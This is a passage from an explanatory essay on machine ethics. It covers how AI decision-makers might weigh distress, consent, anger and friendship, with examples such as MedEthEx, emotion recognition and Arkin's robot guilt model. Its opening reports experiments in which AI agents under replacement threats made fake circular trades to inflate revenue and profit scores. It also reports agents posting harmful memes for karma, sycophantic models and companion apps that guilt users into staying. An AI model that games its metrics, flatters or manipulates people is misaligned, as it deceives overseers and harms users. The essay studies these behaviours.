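The researchers also tried a profit target of $8,000. The same trick works for profit if the accounting rules allow it. Each roaster sold the other a kilogram of coffee for $12,000, though it had cost about $7. Each counted its sale as profit immediately and kept the kilogram it had bought on its books as stock worth $12,000. One roaster then turned away orders from real shops, because roasting more coffee would have used up the $12,000 kilogram. A stricter rule that reduced overpriced stock to a realistic value at the end removed most of the benefit.

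The number of runs with an inflated circular trade depended heavily on which model ran the rival firm:

| Rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, loose accounting | Profit target, strict accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

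Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target and threat, but it refused the offer, writing that the trade "would book revenue that has no real economic substance". Like a bribe, this scheme needs two willing parties, so one firm's refusal was enough to stop it.

The main benchmark had no such target, and no roaster under test traded with its rival or even messaged it. This is only a rough control, because those runs lasted 90 days and the rival was usually Sonnet, which would probably have refused to trade. Sugiura and colleagues also did not test the target without the threat of replacement, so either the target or the threat could have caused the trades.

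A better control changed one sentence in the instructions. When the instructions warned that an external auditor would review every transaction, or stated that sales without economic substance were fraud, two GPT-6 Astra agents made no inflated trades in three runs. They sold real coffee below cost and ended with revenue of about $17,000, short of the target. GPT-6 Astra could evidently avoid inflated trades when warned about them, but it did not avoid them on its own when its instructions left the method open.

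### Why would a system with no salary behave like this?

One explanation is that the model pursues the goal in its instructions and gives too little weight to everything else. The threat of replacement can then matter even if the model doesn't fear it, because a model that has been replaced can't sell any more coffee. The circular trades fit this explanation well, since GPT-6 Astra's messages discussed how the score treated sales and unsold stock, as someone looking for a loophole would.

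The memes fit that explanation less well, because an agent that cared only about karma would have earned more by avoiding the harmful ones. Sakib and colleagues think the models assumed that edgy content earns karma, which they may have learned from human writing. The models may also be imitating desperate people. Experiments in which steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat more suggest this, and an imitator might post the harmful meme even though it gains nothing by doing so.

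Self-preservation seems to matter less than the threats suggest. When Sakib and colleagues had three models advise a client under the same pressure instead of investing for themselves, harmful choices rose by 9 points on average. The models also mentioned a risk or harm in more of their harmful choices as advisers than when their own survival was at stake. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 mentioned a risk or harm in every harmful choice without survival pressure, but in only 43 per cent with it.

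Imitation can also make a model behave better. Professional codes and textbooks warn auditors about job offers from clients, so a model that imitates a textbook auditor will respond to one with suspicion. Its training text may contain fewer warnings about a friendly colleague who thinks the figure is too low. Wang did not test why the models behaved as they did, but this would explain why the colleague often swayed models that the job offer did not.

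Suppose a housing manager tells an AI agent to close forty files a day or be replaced by another model. One applicant can't produce her tenancy agreement, so the quickest way to close her file is to reject it as incomplete. Nobody has offered the agent anything, and the manager may not want the woman turned away. An office that tested the agent only by trying to bribe it would not discover that pressure to meet a quota could affect its decisions.

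## When do the feelings of affected people count?

A housing agent that turns the woman away to meet its quota is basing its decision on the pressure it is under. Her own fear, hunger and exhaustion are facts about her case, but they do not all matter in the same way.

Sleeping in the car has frightened the tenant, and that fear is bad for her even if it affects nothing else. Suppose the landlord also came to the car at midnight and got her to sign a form giving up the flat. Her exhaustion affects whether her signature should count. If she later broke his window in a panic, the panic affects how much blame she deserves. When she arrives at the office furious with him, her anger may be the first sign the office gets that he did something wrong. A program that recorded only "distress: high" would miss these different ways her feelings matter.

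### Distress as a harm

Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, imagine a care-home robot that is fetching drinks and carrying messages when a distressed resident asks it to find a nurse. Ignoring her would violate its duty to prevent harm, which at that moment outranks its duty to do good, so it should find the nurse first. The robot doesn't need to know why she is distressed. Her distress would matter even if it came from a mistake, although explaining the mistake might then be the best remedy.

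But some distress seems to deserve no weight. Suppose the neighbours are upset because the housing office has given a flat to a foreign family. If a program added up everyone's displeasure, the hostility of enough neighbours could outweigh the family's need for a home. The economist John Harsanyi thought that morality should maximise people's satisfaction, but he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. On his view, a program has to take into account why people are upset as well as how upset they are.

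### A refusal made in pain

A person can agree or refuse without doing so freely. In 2006 the Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen described MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers when a competent adult refuses a treatment they have recommended. The worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program considers three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, preventing harm and doing good. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient makes it intentionally, understands what will probably happen without the treatment, and is sufficiently free of constraints. These constraints can be external, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money, or internal, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears and values that are likely to change.

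The worker answers questions about the patient. From the answers, the program gives each of the two actions a score between −2 and +2 for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. It then subtracts the scores for accepting the refusal from the scores for trying again. Suppose that accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 for autonomy and trying again scores −2. The difference is −4. If severe pain makes the refusal less than fully autonomous, the scores might be +1 and −1, a difference of −2. With illustrative scores of this kind, three patients would come out as follows:

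| Patient's situation | Autonomy | Preventing harm | Doing good | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-held religious belief; could die untreated | −4 | +4 | +4 | Accept |
| Severe pain; could die untreated | −2 | +4 | +4 | Try again |
| Severe pain; treatment would help slightly | −2 | 0 | +2 | Accept |

Under the program's principle, the worker should ask the patient again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any harm or give up a large benefit. Pain can therefore justify asking again, but never overruling the patient. The worker must accept a fully autonomous refusal, however much harm it will do.

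The designers used a learning program to derive this principle from four cases in which ethicists agree on the right action. They also gave it the same four cases with the actions swapped, as examples of wrong answers. The program began with the rule that any action is preferable to any other, then added conditions until the rule fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. This kind of dilemma has 18 possible cases, and the rule matched the ethicists' answers in the other 14. If autonomy has two levels, and harm and benefit have three each, the rule leads to trying again in seven of the 18 cases and accepting the refusal in 11.

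MedEthEx's 14 out of 14 is less impressive than it sounds, because every case is a combination of the same three scores and a health worker supplies the answers behind them. The worker has to make the hard judgement, which is whether a patient's pain is bad enough, or her fear irrational enough, to make her refusal less than autonomous. A patient who fears an operation because it leaves one person in ten paralysed has a rational fear. If the worker reports it as irrational, MedEthEx will apply its rule consistently and still give the wrong advice.

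MedEthEx also applies only to refusals. A patient who agrees to an operation because she is terrified and hasn't slept may be no freer than one who refuses it, but the program never prompts the worker to ask her again. The woman who signed at midnight raises the same problem, because she agreed to what the landlord wanted.

### Excusing a person and justifying an act

We justify an act by showing that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. If we admit that it was wrong, we can still excuse the person by arguing that she does not deserve the full blame for it. Suppose the woman breaks a window of the flat to fetch her son's inhaler. His need for it justifies breaking the window, whether or not she is calm. If she smashes the landlord's windscreen in a rage, nothing justifies that, but her anger at what he did may partly excuse her.

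The difference between a justification and an excuse also matters for what other people may do. A neighbour may help her reach the inhaler but shouldn't help her smash the windscreen. The difference can also affect who may fight back. J. C. Smith's *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law* discusses Stephen Waldorf, whom London police shot in 1983 after mistaking him for a wanted man. If the officers' mistake only excused the shooting, it is easier to argue that Waldorf had a right to resist.

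### Which anger excuses a killing?

Criminal courts have to decide which feelings reduce blame, and they need rules that juries can apply. In England and Wales, under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, a killer who would otherwise be guilty of murder is guilty of manslaughter instead if:

- the killing resulted from a loss of self-control, whether or not it was sudden;
- the loss of self-control had a "qualifying trigger";
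- a person of the killer's sex and age, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted in a similar way in the killer's circumstances.

One trigger is the killer's fear of serious violence from the victim, against the killer or another identified person. The other is something said or done that was extremely grave and gave the killer a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged. The two can combine. According to the official notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, the fear must be genuine but need not be reasonable, whereas the jury decides objectively whether the sense of being wronged was justifiable.

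Strong anger is not enough. A man with a short temper gets no allowance for it, because the jury compares him with someone of normal self-restraint. Parliament also excluded killings done in "a considered desire for revenge", and triggers that the killer incited as an excuse for violence. Sexual infidelity does not count as a trigger either, but the Court of Appeal held in *Clinton* (2012) that a jury may consider it as the context for another trigger.

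The word "justifiable" applies to the killer's sense of being wronged, not to the killing. He may have been right to be angry, but he is still guilty of manslaughter.

The older defence of provocation, which Parliament abolished in the same Act, set no minimum for how serious the provocation had to be. Clough (2010) points out in *Loss of self-control as a defence* that the new defence covers fear as well as anger. This matters to people who kill an abuser because they are afraid of him.

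A recent case shows how hard it can be to classify a state of mind. In October 2026, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent a 2019 murder conviction back to the Court of Appeal. A woman had allegedly attacked a man's van with a hammer and a knife, and she died in the fight that followed. The man claimed self-defence, which would have justified what he did, while the prosecution said he was retaliating. Nobody asked the jury to consider whether he had lost control, but the Commission thinks there was enough evidence for them to decide that.

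The law may soon change. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposes in *Homicide Offences* (2026) to replace manslaughter in these cases with a verdict of "murder with a partial defence" when the killer intended to kill. The new label would make clearer that the killer's state reduces his blame without changing what he did. The consultation closed on 30 September. According to the project page, *Law of homicide*, proposals on the defences themselves are due in summer 2027 and the final report in 2028.

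These defences apply only to murder because a murder conviction carries a mandatory life sentence. For other crimes, a judge can take reduced blame into account when sentencing, and can also show mercy. Ordinary stress, such as the woman's three nights without sleep before she smashed the windscreen, usually counts in sentencing rather than as a defence.

### Acting under a threat

A person who commits a crime because of a threat may have the defence of duress. In *Criminal Law Directions*, Monaghan (2022) divides the test into whether the defendant acted because he reasonably feared serious injury, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing his characteristics, would have responded in the same way. The Judicial Commission of NSW, in Australia, warns in a model jury direction that duress "is not a concession to individual frailty". In England, people cannot use the defence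 if they chose to join criminals when they should have foreseen threats of violence, according to *R v HASAN (2005)*, a case summary from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association.

A defendant who pleads duress must have had a reasonable fear, while one who pleads loss of control needs only a genuine fear. The stricter test for duress makes sense because duress leads to an acquittal, whereas loss of control only reduces murder to manslaughter.

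The CPS's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018), states that duress is never a defence to murder or attempted murder. This rule is harder to defend. BSB Solicitors' *But I had no choice!* describes the case of *Wilson* (2007), in which a 13-year-old boy who was powerless to disobey his father could not use the defence. One argument for the rule is that the victim of a coerced killing has usually threatened nobody. That is a good reason to deny that the killing was justified, but it doesn't show that the boy deserved the full blame. A program that learned about blame from the criminal law would learn this rule along with the more sensible ones.

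### Anger that reports a wrong

The woman's anger may also be evidence. Suppose that of every 100 applicants who complain about a landlord, 20 were illegally evicted, and that 16 of those 20 are visibly angry, as are 16 of the other 80. Half of the angry applicants were illegally evicted, compared with a fifth of all applicants. The officer therefore has a good reason to look into an angry applicant's complaint. But if she investigates only angry applicants, she will miss the four calm ones who were illegally evicted.

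A critic may object that giving weight to feelings rewards whoever displays them most. If applicants learn that angry people get rooms, the other 80 have a reason to act angry too. Once 64 of them do, people in both groups are equally likely to look angry, so the officer can't use anger to tell the groups apart. Applicants who are too ill, proud or afraid of officials to make a scene lose out.

A display of emotion is evidence for the officer to check, and she should base her decision on what she finds. She can ask a neighbour about the locks or go and look at the door. Once she knows that the landlord changed the locks, how loudly the woman complains adds nothing on that point. Language models get this wrong when their ratings shift with irrelevant emotional wording even though the facts are the same.

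Checking is harder when the distress itself is what matters, because there is no door to inspect. The officer can still ask how the woman has been sleeping and whether her son has noticed a change in her.

Ranking applicants by distress alone could be unfair even if a program measured distress perfectly. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies and suppress their suffering to survive. A man who has slept rough for ten years may feel less distress about tonight than someone sleeping rough for the first time, and the program would then rank him lower because he has adapted. It should therefore also count the lack of food and shelter directly.

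### Can a machine tell what someone feels?

To take people's feelings into account, a machine first has to detect them. Many attempts to build such machines have relied on faces. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues found that people in Papua New Guinea who had little contact with outsiders could match photographs of faces to short emotional stories. He concluded that a few basic emotions have the same expressions everywhere.

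Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found the link between emotions and facial expressions much too loose for reading emotions from faces. Angry people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time, so a program that looked for scowls would miss most of them, and it would also flag people who were just concentrating. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies that measured both emotions and facial movements. They found that the complete expected expression accompanied the emotion about 13 per cent of the time, or 23 per cent if partial expressions are counted.

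However, Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 facial expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. But nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt, and a pattern across millions of videos may be of little use in judging what one woman at a desk feels.

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Lauren Rhue (2018) tested two commercial systems on photographs of professional basketball players. One rated black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. In 2022, Microsoft withdrew emotion detection from its public face-analysis service, partly because scientists do not agree on what emotions are.

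Written words raise related problems. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, lists 50 ethical considerations for people who build or use these systems. He says a machine can never infer someone's true emotional state, but he thinks it can sometimes infer a small part of what a person feels or is trying to convey, well enough to be useful, roughly as machine translation is useful without real understanding.

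Mohammad distinguishes between estimating what a writer feels, what she wants to convey, what a reader would think she feels, and how emotional her language is. He warns that many systems measure only the last of these, even though their stated purpose is something else. If the woman writes only "we have been in the car since Sunday", such a system may classify her as calm. He also worries that a system which recognises only some ways of expressing emotion will treat other ways as abnormal.

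Language models have since become good at a different task, working out what people would probably feel in a given situation. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original studies. A model with this ability could infer from the nights in the car that the woman is probably afraid, even if she writes plainly. But the tests are about invented people and have answer keys, so a high score doesn't show that a model knows what a particular applicant feels, and the model would still have to ask her.

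### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems for inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The lawmakers mainly cited the systems' weak scientific basis and the power that employers and schools have over the people they would monitor.

The ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this exception is narrow, and an employer can't use it to monitor staff for general stress or burnout. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions under the Act, so the ban doesn't stop a company from using a system that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, and doesn't apply to software that looks for anger in the wording of an email.

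Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to tell the people it is used on. Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

If the housing office were in the EU, the law would ban the manager from using a camera to check whether the officer was angry. The ban would not stop him from pointing the same camera at the woman, because she is neither an employee nor a student. It also would not prevent the use of a language model to detect fear in her application, although the model could easily misclassify plain writing as calm.

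## Should a machine give weight to friendship?

The woman's fear and hunger give any official the same reasons to help her, but how strong a claim the housing officer's friend has depends on who is deciding. The officer once promised to help him, while a colleague who has never met him owes him only what the office owes every applicant. If friendship creates reasons that only a friend has, a machine that treats everyone alike may overlook them.

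### The archbishop and the chambermaid

The English philosopher William Godwin thought that personal ties should make no difference to what justice requires. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he imagined a fire from which someone can rescue either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid, but not both. Fénelon is about to write *Télémaque*, a book that Godwin expected to benefit thousands of readers, so Godwin would save him, even if the chambermaid were Godwin's own mother. "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'", he asked, that it should change the answer? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* counts this "famous fire cause" among his lasting contributions to moral philosophy.

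The example combines the claim that Fénelon's life is worth more because of the good he will do with the claim that being someone's mother adds nothing. A person could reject the claim about Fénelon and still be impartial, by tossing a coin to choose between saving her mother and saving another chambermaid. Most people would find that just as strange, so they object to Godwin's impartiality as well as to his ranking archbishops above servants.

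In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), the British philosopher Bernard Williams objected to how an impartial person would think. He described a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. The man might reason that she is his wife and that morality permits saving one's wife in situations like this. Williams wrote that this gives the man "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped it would be enough for him to see that it was her.

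Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, made a similar point about friends. Suppose you are bored and lonely in hospital, and Smith comes to see you. You thank him, and he tells you he came because it was his duty. At first you think he is being modest, but he means it, and the visit is worth much less to you. Stocker concluded that people who are moved only by what modern ethical theories call valuable will miss out on things like friendship.

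Neither example shows that people should favour friends over strangers in greater need. Smith was right to visit, and the husband was presumably right to save his wife, but the problem was their motives. An assistant program could remind Smith of visiting hours and order the flowers, but it couldn't make him want to go.

### An impartial case for favouring friends

The philosopher Peter Railton tried to show that someone who wants to do the most good can still be a proper friend. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton 1984) compares two husbands. John says he looks after Anne because people should help where they are well placed to, and he knows her needs best. Juan at first says only that he loves Linda. When a friend presses him about needier people, he adds that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that those who try to save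 the world by themselves burn out.

Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. A consequentialist judges acts by how much good they do. John tries to calculate this whenever he acts, but Juan doesn't, because he knows that constant calculation would spoil things that make life good. Juan would still change how he lived if he came to think it was morally indefensible. Railton compares him to a tennis player who wins more often once he stops thinking about winning and becomes absorbed in the game.

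In Railton's hardest case, Juan and Linda live apart and meet every other week. Linda is feeling low, so Juan pays for an extra trip to see her. The fare would have helped a charity dig a well in a village suffering from drought, and Juan knows that this would do more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness. Railton accepts that the trip is the wrong act. But he thinks Juan may still have the best character Juan could have, because a less devoted Juan might become cynical and self-centred.

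An example with invented figures shows how this could be true. Suppose Juan sets aside £1,000 a year for charity for 30 years, but each year he spends £200 of it on an extra trip and gives away the rest, for a total of £24,000. A less devoted Juan never makes the trip, but he cares less about everyone and gives only £500 a year, or £15,000 in total. The devoted Juan does more good, even though each trip is a mistake.

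The argument depends on those figures. If devotion to Linda made Juan no more generous to strangers, Railton would have to advise him to become less devoted. But many people will feel that Juan should care about Linda whether or not it helps anyone else.

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton misidentifies the source of the problem. The kind of relationship two people have depends on the conditions under which they would end it as well as on their day-to-day motives. Juan would leave Linda if the marriage stopped being for the best overall. Railton answers that nearly all commitments have conditions, and that a real friendship can end when people change or move away. That is true, but those conditions concern the two friends. If Juan would leave Linda because strangers elsewhere needed him more, she has reason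 to feel less secure than most wives.

*The Alienation Objection* describes another reply, that wanting the general good already includes caring about each person directly. This would let Juan help Linda for her own sake, but it doesn't explain why he may care about her more than about the villagers.

Railton's argument is much weaker as a reason for a machine to have friends of its own. It relies on limits of human psychology, since Juan can't stay devoted to Linda if he sets that devotion aside whenever a well needs digging. A programmer can write that exception into a rule-based program. Language models are harder to control this precisely, because training gives them general tendencies that may spread further than their developers intended. Even so, nobody has shown that a model would help strangers less if it had no favourites.

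### Helping a friend move a body

Friendship can also lead people to do wrong. *Friendship and Moral Danger* (Cocking and Kennett, 2000) gives an example from the film *Death in Brunswick*. Carl accidentally kills a man named Mustapha and shows the body to his friend Dave. Dave wants to call the police, but Carl begs him not to, saying he couldn't cope with prison. Dave, who works at a cemetery, opens a coffin in an open grave, stamps on the corpse inside to make room, and hides Mustapha's body there. Later, both men tell Mustapha's widow and son that they know nothing.

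Cocking and Kennett argue that a relationship that leads people morally astray can still be a real friendship, and that such friendships are valuable in their own right. On their view, Dave can be a true friend to Carl even though he did not persuade him to confess. This is compatible with saying that Dave did wrong, since his loyalty makes him a good friend but does not justify his actions to the widow.

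Dave's choice is extreme, but the tendency behind it is common. *When people close to us behave immorally, we are inclined to protect* (Warren, 2019) describes research in which people were inclined to shield friends and relatives who had committed crimes, even especially serious ones. McManus, Mason and Young (2021) cite an experiment in which people were more willing to help a sibling in danger through negligence than an acquaintance in danger through no fault of their own.

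### A gift, a child and a courtroom

Whether someone may favour a friend depends largely on what she is giving and in what role. She may leave her savings to a friend, and nobody else can object that they deserved the money more. A parent must feed her own child before a stranger. Someone who makes a promise to a friend must normally keep it, but a judge must not hear a friend's case.

These rules apply however strongly the judge feels. A judge who is sure she could be fair to her friend should still withdraw, and so should a judge who has come to hate him. In *Porter v Magill* (2001), the House of Lords held that English courts should ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. This observer is similar to Firth's ideal observer but less idealized, and doesn't need to know what the judge feels.

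The housing officer may, as a friend, offer the man her sofa or lend him a deposit, and after her promise she probably ought to do something like this. But the room she gives out as an official belongs to the public, so she should let a colleague decide who gets it, and the colleague should give the friendship no weight.

Ordinary people also seem to want different things from friends and leaders. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four online studies with 2,086 participants in total. In one story, a woman must choose between cheering up her lonely mother and helping to rebuild flood victims' houses. In another, a woman must choose between paying for her grandson's car repairs and giving the money to a health charity.

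In each study, most participants who read these stories thought she should help her relative, from 63 per cent in the first study to 85 per cent in the last. In the second study, 83 per cent favoured the relative when the choice was about money, but only 55 per cent did when it was about time.

Participants then rated someone who had favoured either the relative or the strangers. In the first study this was the woman herself, and in the others it was a person giving an opinion about her choice. The table gives average ratings for each role, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), with the person who favoured the relative first:

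| Role | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 6.10 / 5.05 | 5.39 / 4.78 | 5.39 / 4.88 | 5.38 / 4.54 |
| Spouse | 6.09 / 4.90 | 5.25 / 4.55 | 5.34 / 4.55 | 5.28 / 4.31 |
| Boss | 5.33 / 5.33 | 4.75 / 4.70 | 5.02 / 4.66 | 4.86 / 4.68 |
| Political leader | 4.53 / 5.13 | 4.08 / 4.46 | 4.50 / 4.51 | 4.16 / 4.43 |

Participants always preferred friends and spouses who favoured the relative. In the first two studies they preferred political leaders who favoured strangers, but the later studies found no significant difference. In three of the four studies, participants considered both kinds of person equally moral. In the fourth, they rated the impartial person as slightly less moral but credited her with more altruistic motives.

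These results are only indirect evidence about officials, because the woman in the stories was spending her own money or weekend. The stories were also about relatives, and people may feel less strongly about friends. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) came closer to the officer's situation in *What We Owe to Family*. Their participants generally thought worse of someone who helped a stranger instead of a relative, but when the person's role required impartiality, they thought worse of someone who helped the relative. This shows what people expect from others, and it agrees with the rule for judges.

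### When the machine decides for the public

A program that allocates rooms has the officer's public role but no private one. It has made no promises and has no home of its own where a friend could stay. A person may favour her friends with what she owns, but the program doesn't own the public housing it allocates, so that permission doesn't apply.

A machine may still have something like favourites. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. The models tested are now old, and the study used summaries rather than housing applications. But if one applicant has polished his letter with the same model that the office uses to rank the letters, the office should check whether this helps him, because the woman in the car may have written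 hers by hand.

The officer's friendship should not affect the program's ranking either. The program may still need a record of the friendship, so that it can send the friend's file to somebody else if the officer can override its decisions.

Friendships between the people affected, however, are morally relevant, and an impartial program should count them for every applicant. Suppose the woman's best friend looks after her son while she works nights. She could lose her job if she were given a room on the other side of the city. An elderly applicant may depend on a neighbour who brings him meals and would notice if he fell. The program would be counting the help the woman gets from her friend, and it would count the same help from a sister or a paid childminder.

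This is unfair to lonely applicants, who may have no friendships to list on the form, while someone with many friends has more ties that a move could damage. The program can't entirely avoid this unfairness, but it can reduce it by treating isolation as a need in itself.

### When the machine works for one person

A personal assistant is supposed to take its user's side to some extent. If the woman asks one to help with her application, it should present her case as well as it honestly can, without giving equal space to the needs of the other two applicants. In *AI Loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue that such systems should be loyal to their users, roughly as doctors and lawyers are to clients. They see the company behind the assistant as the main threat to this loyalty, because it might earn more when the assistant recommends one product over another.

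Loyalty of this kind comes from a role, as a lawyer's does, and doesn't require affection. It also has limits. Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. The woman's assistant could leave the other applicants to make their own cases, but it shouldn't falsely claim that she has a second child.

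An assistant also has to deal with its user's friendships. Suppose the officer has an assistant that reads her messages and finds her old promise to her friend. An assistant built on Godwin's principle would have no reason to mention it, and might suggest that she give her spare cash to whoever needs it most. A better assistant would remind her of the promise, help her work out whether she can afford to lend him a deposit, and suggest that she pass his file to a colleague. To do this, it has to understand what friends owe each other and the limits of those obligations, but it doesn't need to have a friend, just as the Andersons' care robot doesn't need to have suffered.

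Railton's argument works better for users' friendships than it did for the machine's own. If close relationships do as much good as Juan believes, a designer who cares about everyone equally has a reason to build assistants that protect those relationships. An assistant that kept asking Juan whether someone else needed him more would make him think about his relationships the way John does.

Existing models may not weigh friendship well. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* found that they put fairness first when they judge what is right, so a user who asks whether to report a friend may get more impartial advice than most people would follow. That advice could be good if the friend is Carl, but it would be worse if the friend had only borrowed a library book on someone else's card.

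Models can also take the user's side too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than other people did, including in cases that involved deception or manipulation. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better.

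Suppose the officer tells her assistant about last week's quarrel with her friend. If it assures her that she was right, it looks loyal, but she may lose the friendship. A human friend might have told her to apologise. Railton makes the related point that strong affection can stop someone seeing what another person actually needs. Flattery from an assistant fails the user in a similar way, though affection isn't the cause.

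### When the machine is supposed to be the friend

A companion is a program designed for conversation and company, often over months or years, and the friendship in question is supposedly the machine's own. Aristotle thought that friends must wish each other well and know that they do, so on his view a program without feelings or wishes can't be a friend. The philosopher John Danaher replied in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that people judge their human friends by how they behave, so a robot that consistently behaved like a friend could count as one.

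Even if Danaher is right, behaving like a friend includes not exploiting the other person, and some AI companions fail at this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on companion apps. In more than a third, the app tried to stop the user from leaving, for instance by making him feel guilty. The company benefits when he stays, so the apparent affection may serve the company's interests over the user's.

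The user's attachment can be real whatever the companion is. If the company plans to shut the service down, his grief counts as a harm, so the company has a duty to warn him and give him time. That duty doesn't give the companion a reason to favour him over other people when their interests conflict.

Suppose a user tells his AI companion that he has killed a man by accident and asks where to hide the body. A companion trained on human stories may have learned that loyal friends help. People who sympathise with Dave can at least point to a friendship that was valuable to both men and that he would have damaged by calling the police. Unless the companion can really be a friend, it has no comparable reason to weigh against what the widow is owed. It can stay kind, keep him talking and help him find a lawyer, but it should not help him hide the body.

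## How can a machine weigh the relevant states and ignore the rest?

A housing program needs to represent the woman's fear and hunger and keep the officer's hunger out of the decision. Existing designs differ mainly in whose states they represent. Some give the machine an emotion-like variable of its own, while others record the condition of the person it serves. Programs that learn from past decisions can also reproduce the effects of the decision-makers' moods.

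### A robot that loses its weapons

Ronald Arkin's model of guilt for armed robots represents a state of the machine itself. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes guilt as a number that rises when the robot does more damage than it predicted, but doesn't claim that the robot feels guilty.

Before firing, the robot estimates how many civilians the shot will kill and how much property it will damage. Afterwards it compares the estimate with what its own sensors and people on the ground report. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the program adds to the robot's guilt:

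guilt added = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is the seriousness of what happened, *θ* is a threshold that someone sets for each robot before the mission, and *a* is a scaling factor that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. To find *β*, the program multiplies each kind of harm by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 1 for each civilian casualty, 50 for civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and 25 for excessive damage to buildings. Any casualty on the robot's own side produces maximum guilt.

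In one simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter drops a bomb that was predicted to harm no civilians, but it kills two and badly damages a building. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the threshold is apparently zero. The helicopter's guilt value rises by 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

Guilt never falls during a mission. As it rises, the robot loses its weapons, starting with the most destructive. With its guilt at 57.75, the helicopter can no longer use bombs, so it fires missiles at its next target. The strike causes more civilian casualties than predicted and guilt reaches the maximum of 100, so the helicopter loses all its weapons. It can still do reconnaissance, but it stays unarmed until someone reviews the mission or an operator takes responsibility for overriding the rule.

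It makes sense for a robot to act on this kind of guilt, because it is evidence that the robot's estimates are unreliable. But the weights measure surprise more than harm. Only 2 of the 77 points before scaling come from the deaths themselves. If the robot had predicted the deaths and the target had been important enough to allow them, they would have added at most 1.5 to its guilt. The scaling factor is also hard to justify. In a high-importance mission, *a* is 0.5, so the same mistake would add only 38.5, although the robot's estimates would be no more reliable. A commander might reasonably accept more risk in an important mission, but raising the maximum would be a clearer way to do that.

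In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) objects that this guilt comes only after the robot has done harm, and that few battlefield situations are similar enough for it to learn from its mistakes. The part of the design that would turn mistakes into new rules did not exist in 2012, so his doubt about learning remains open. However, taking weapons away also helps in unfamiliar situations, because the robot can't hit the wrong target with a weapon it no longer has.

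Arkin and his colleagues tested the model only in simulation, using values they describe as arbitrary. The model has no variable for compassion, but they argue that a robot that obeys the laws of war already shows it, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add compassion and empathy to robots that look after children or elderly people.

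A housing office could use the same idea without calling it guilt. If three of the program's refusals were overturned on appeal in one month, the program could no longer refuse anyone and could only make recommendations.

### Moral Coppélia

Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, built a program for dilemmas in which a patient refuses treatment, the same kind that MedEthEx handles. For each action, the program estimates how far the action serves each duty, from −1 to 1, and multiplies each estimate by that duty's weight. It adds the results to get the action's morality. The weights are 1 for respecting autonomy, 0.74 for preventing harm and 0.52 for doing good.

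Suppose a patient has an irrational fear of medicines and refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life. Trying again to persuade him scores −0.5 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other two duties, so its morality, the weighted sum of these scores, is −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. Accepting his refusal scores −0.76, so the program recommends trying again, as expert ethicists do.

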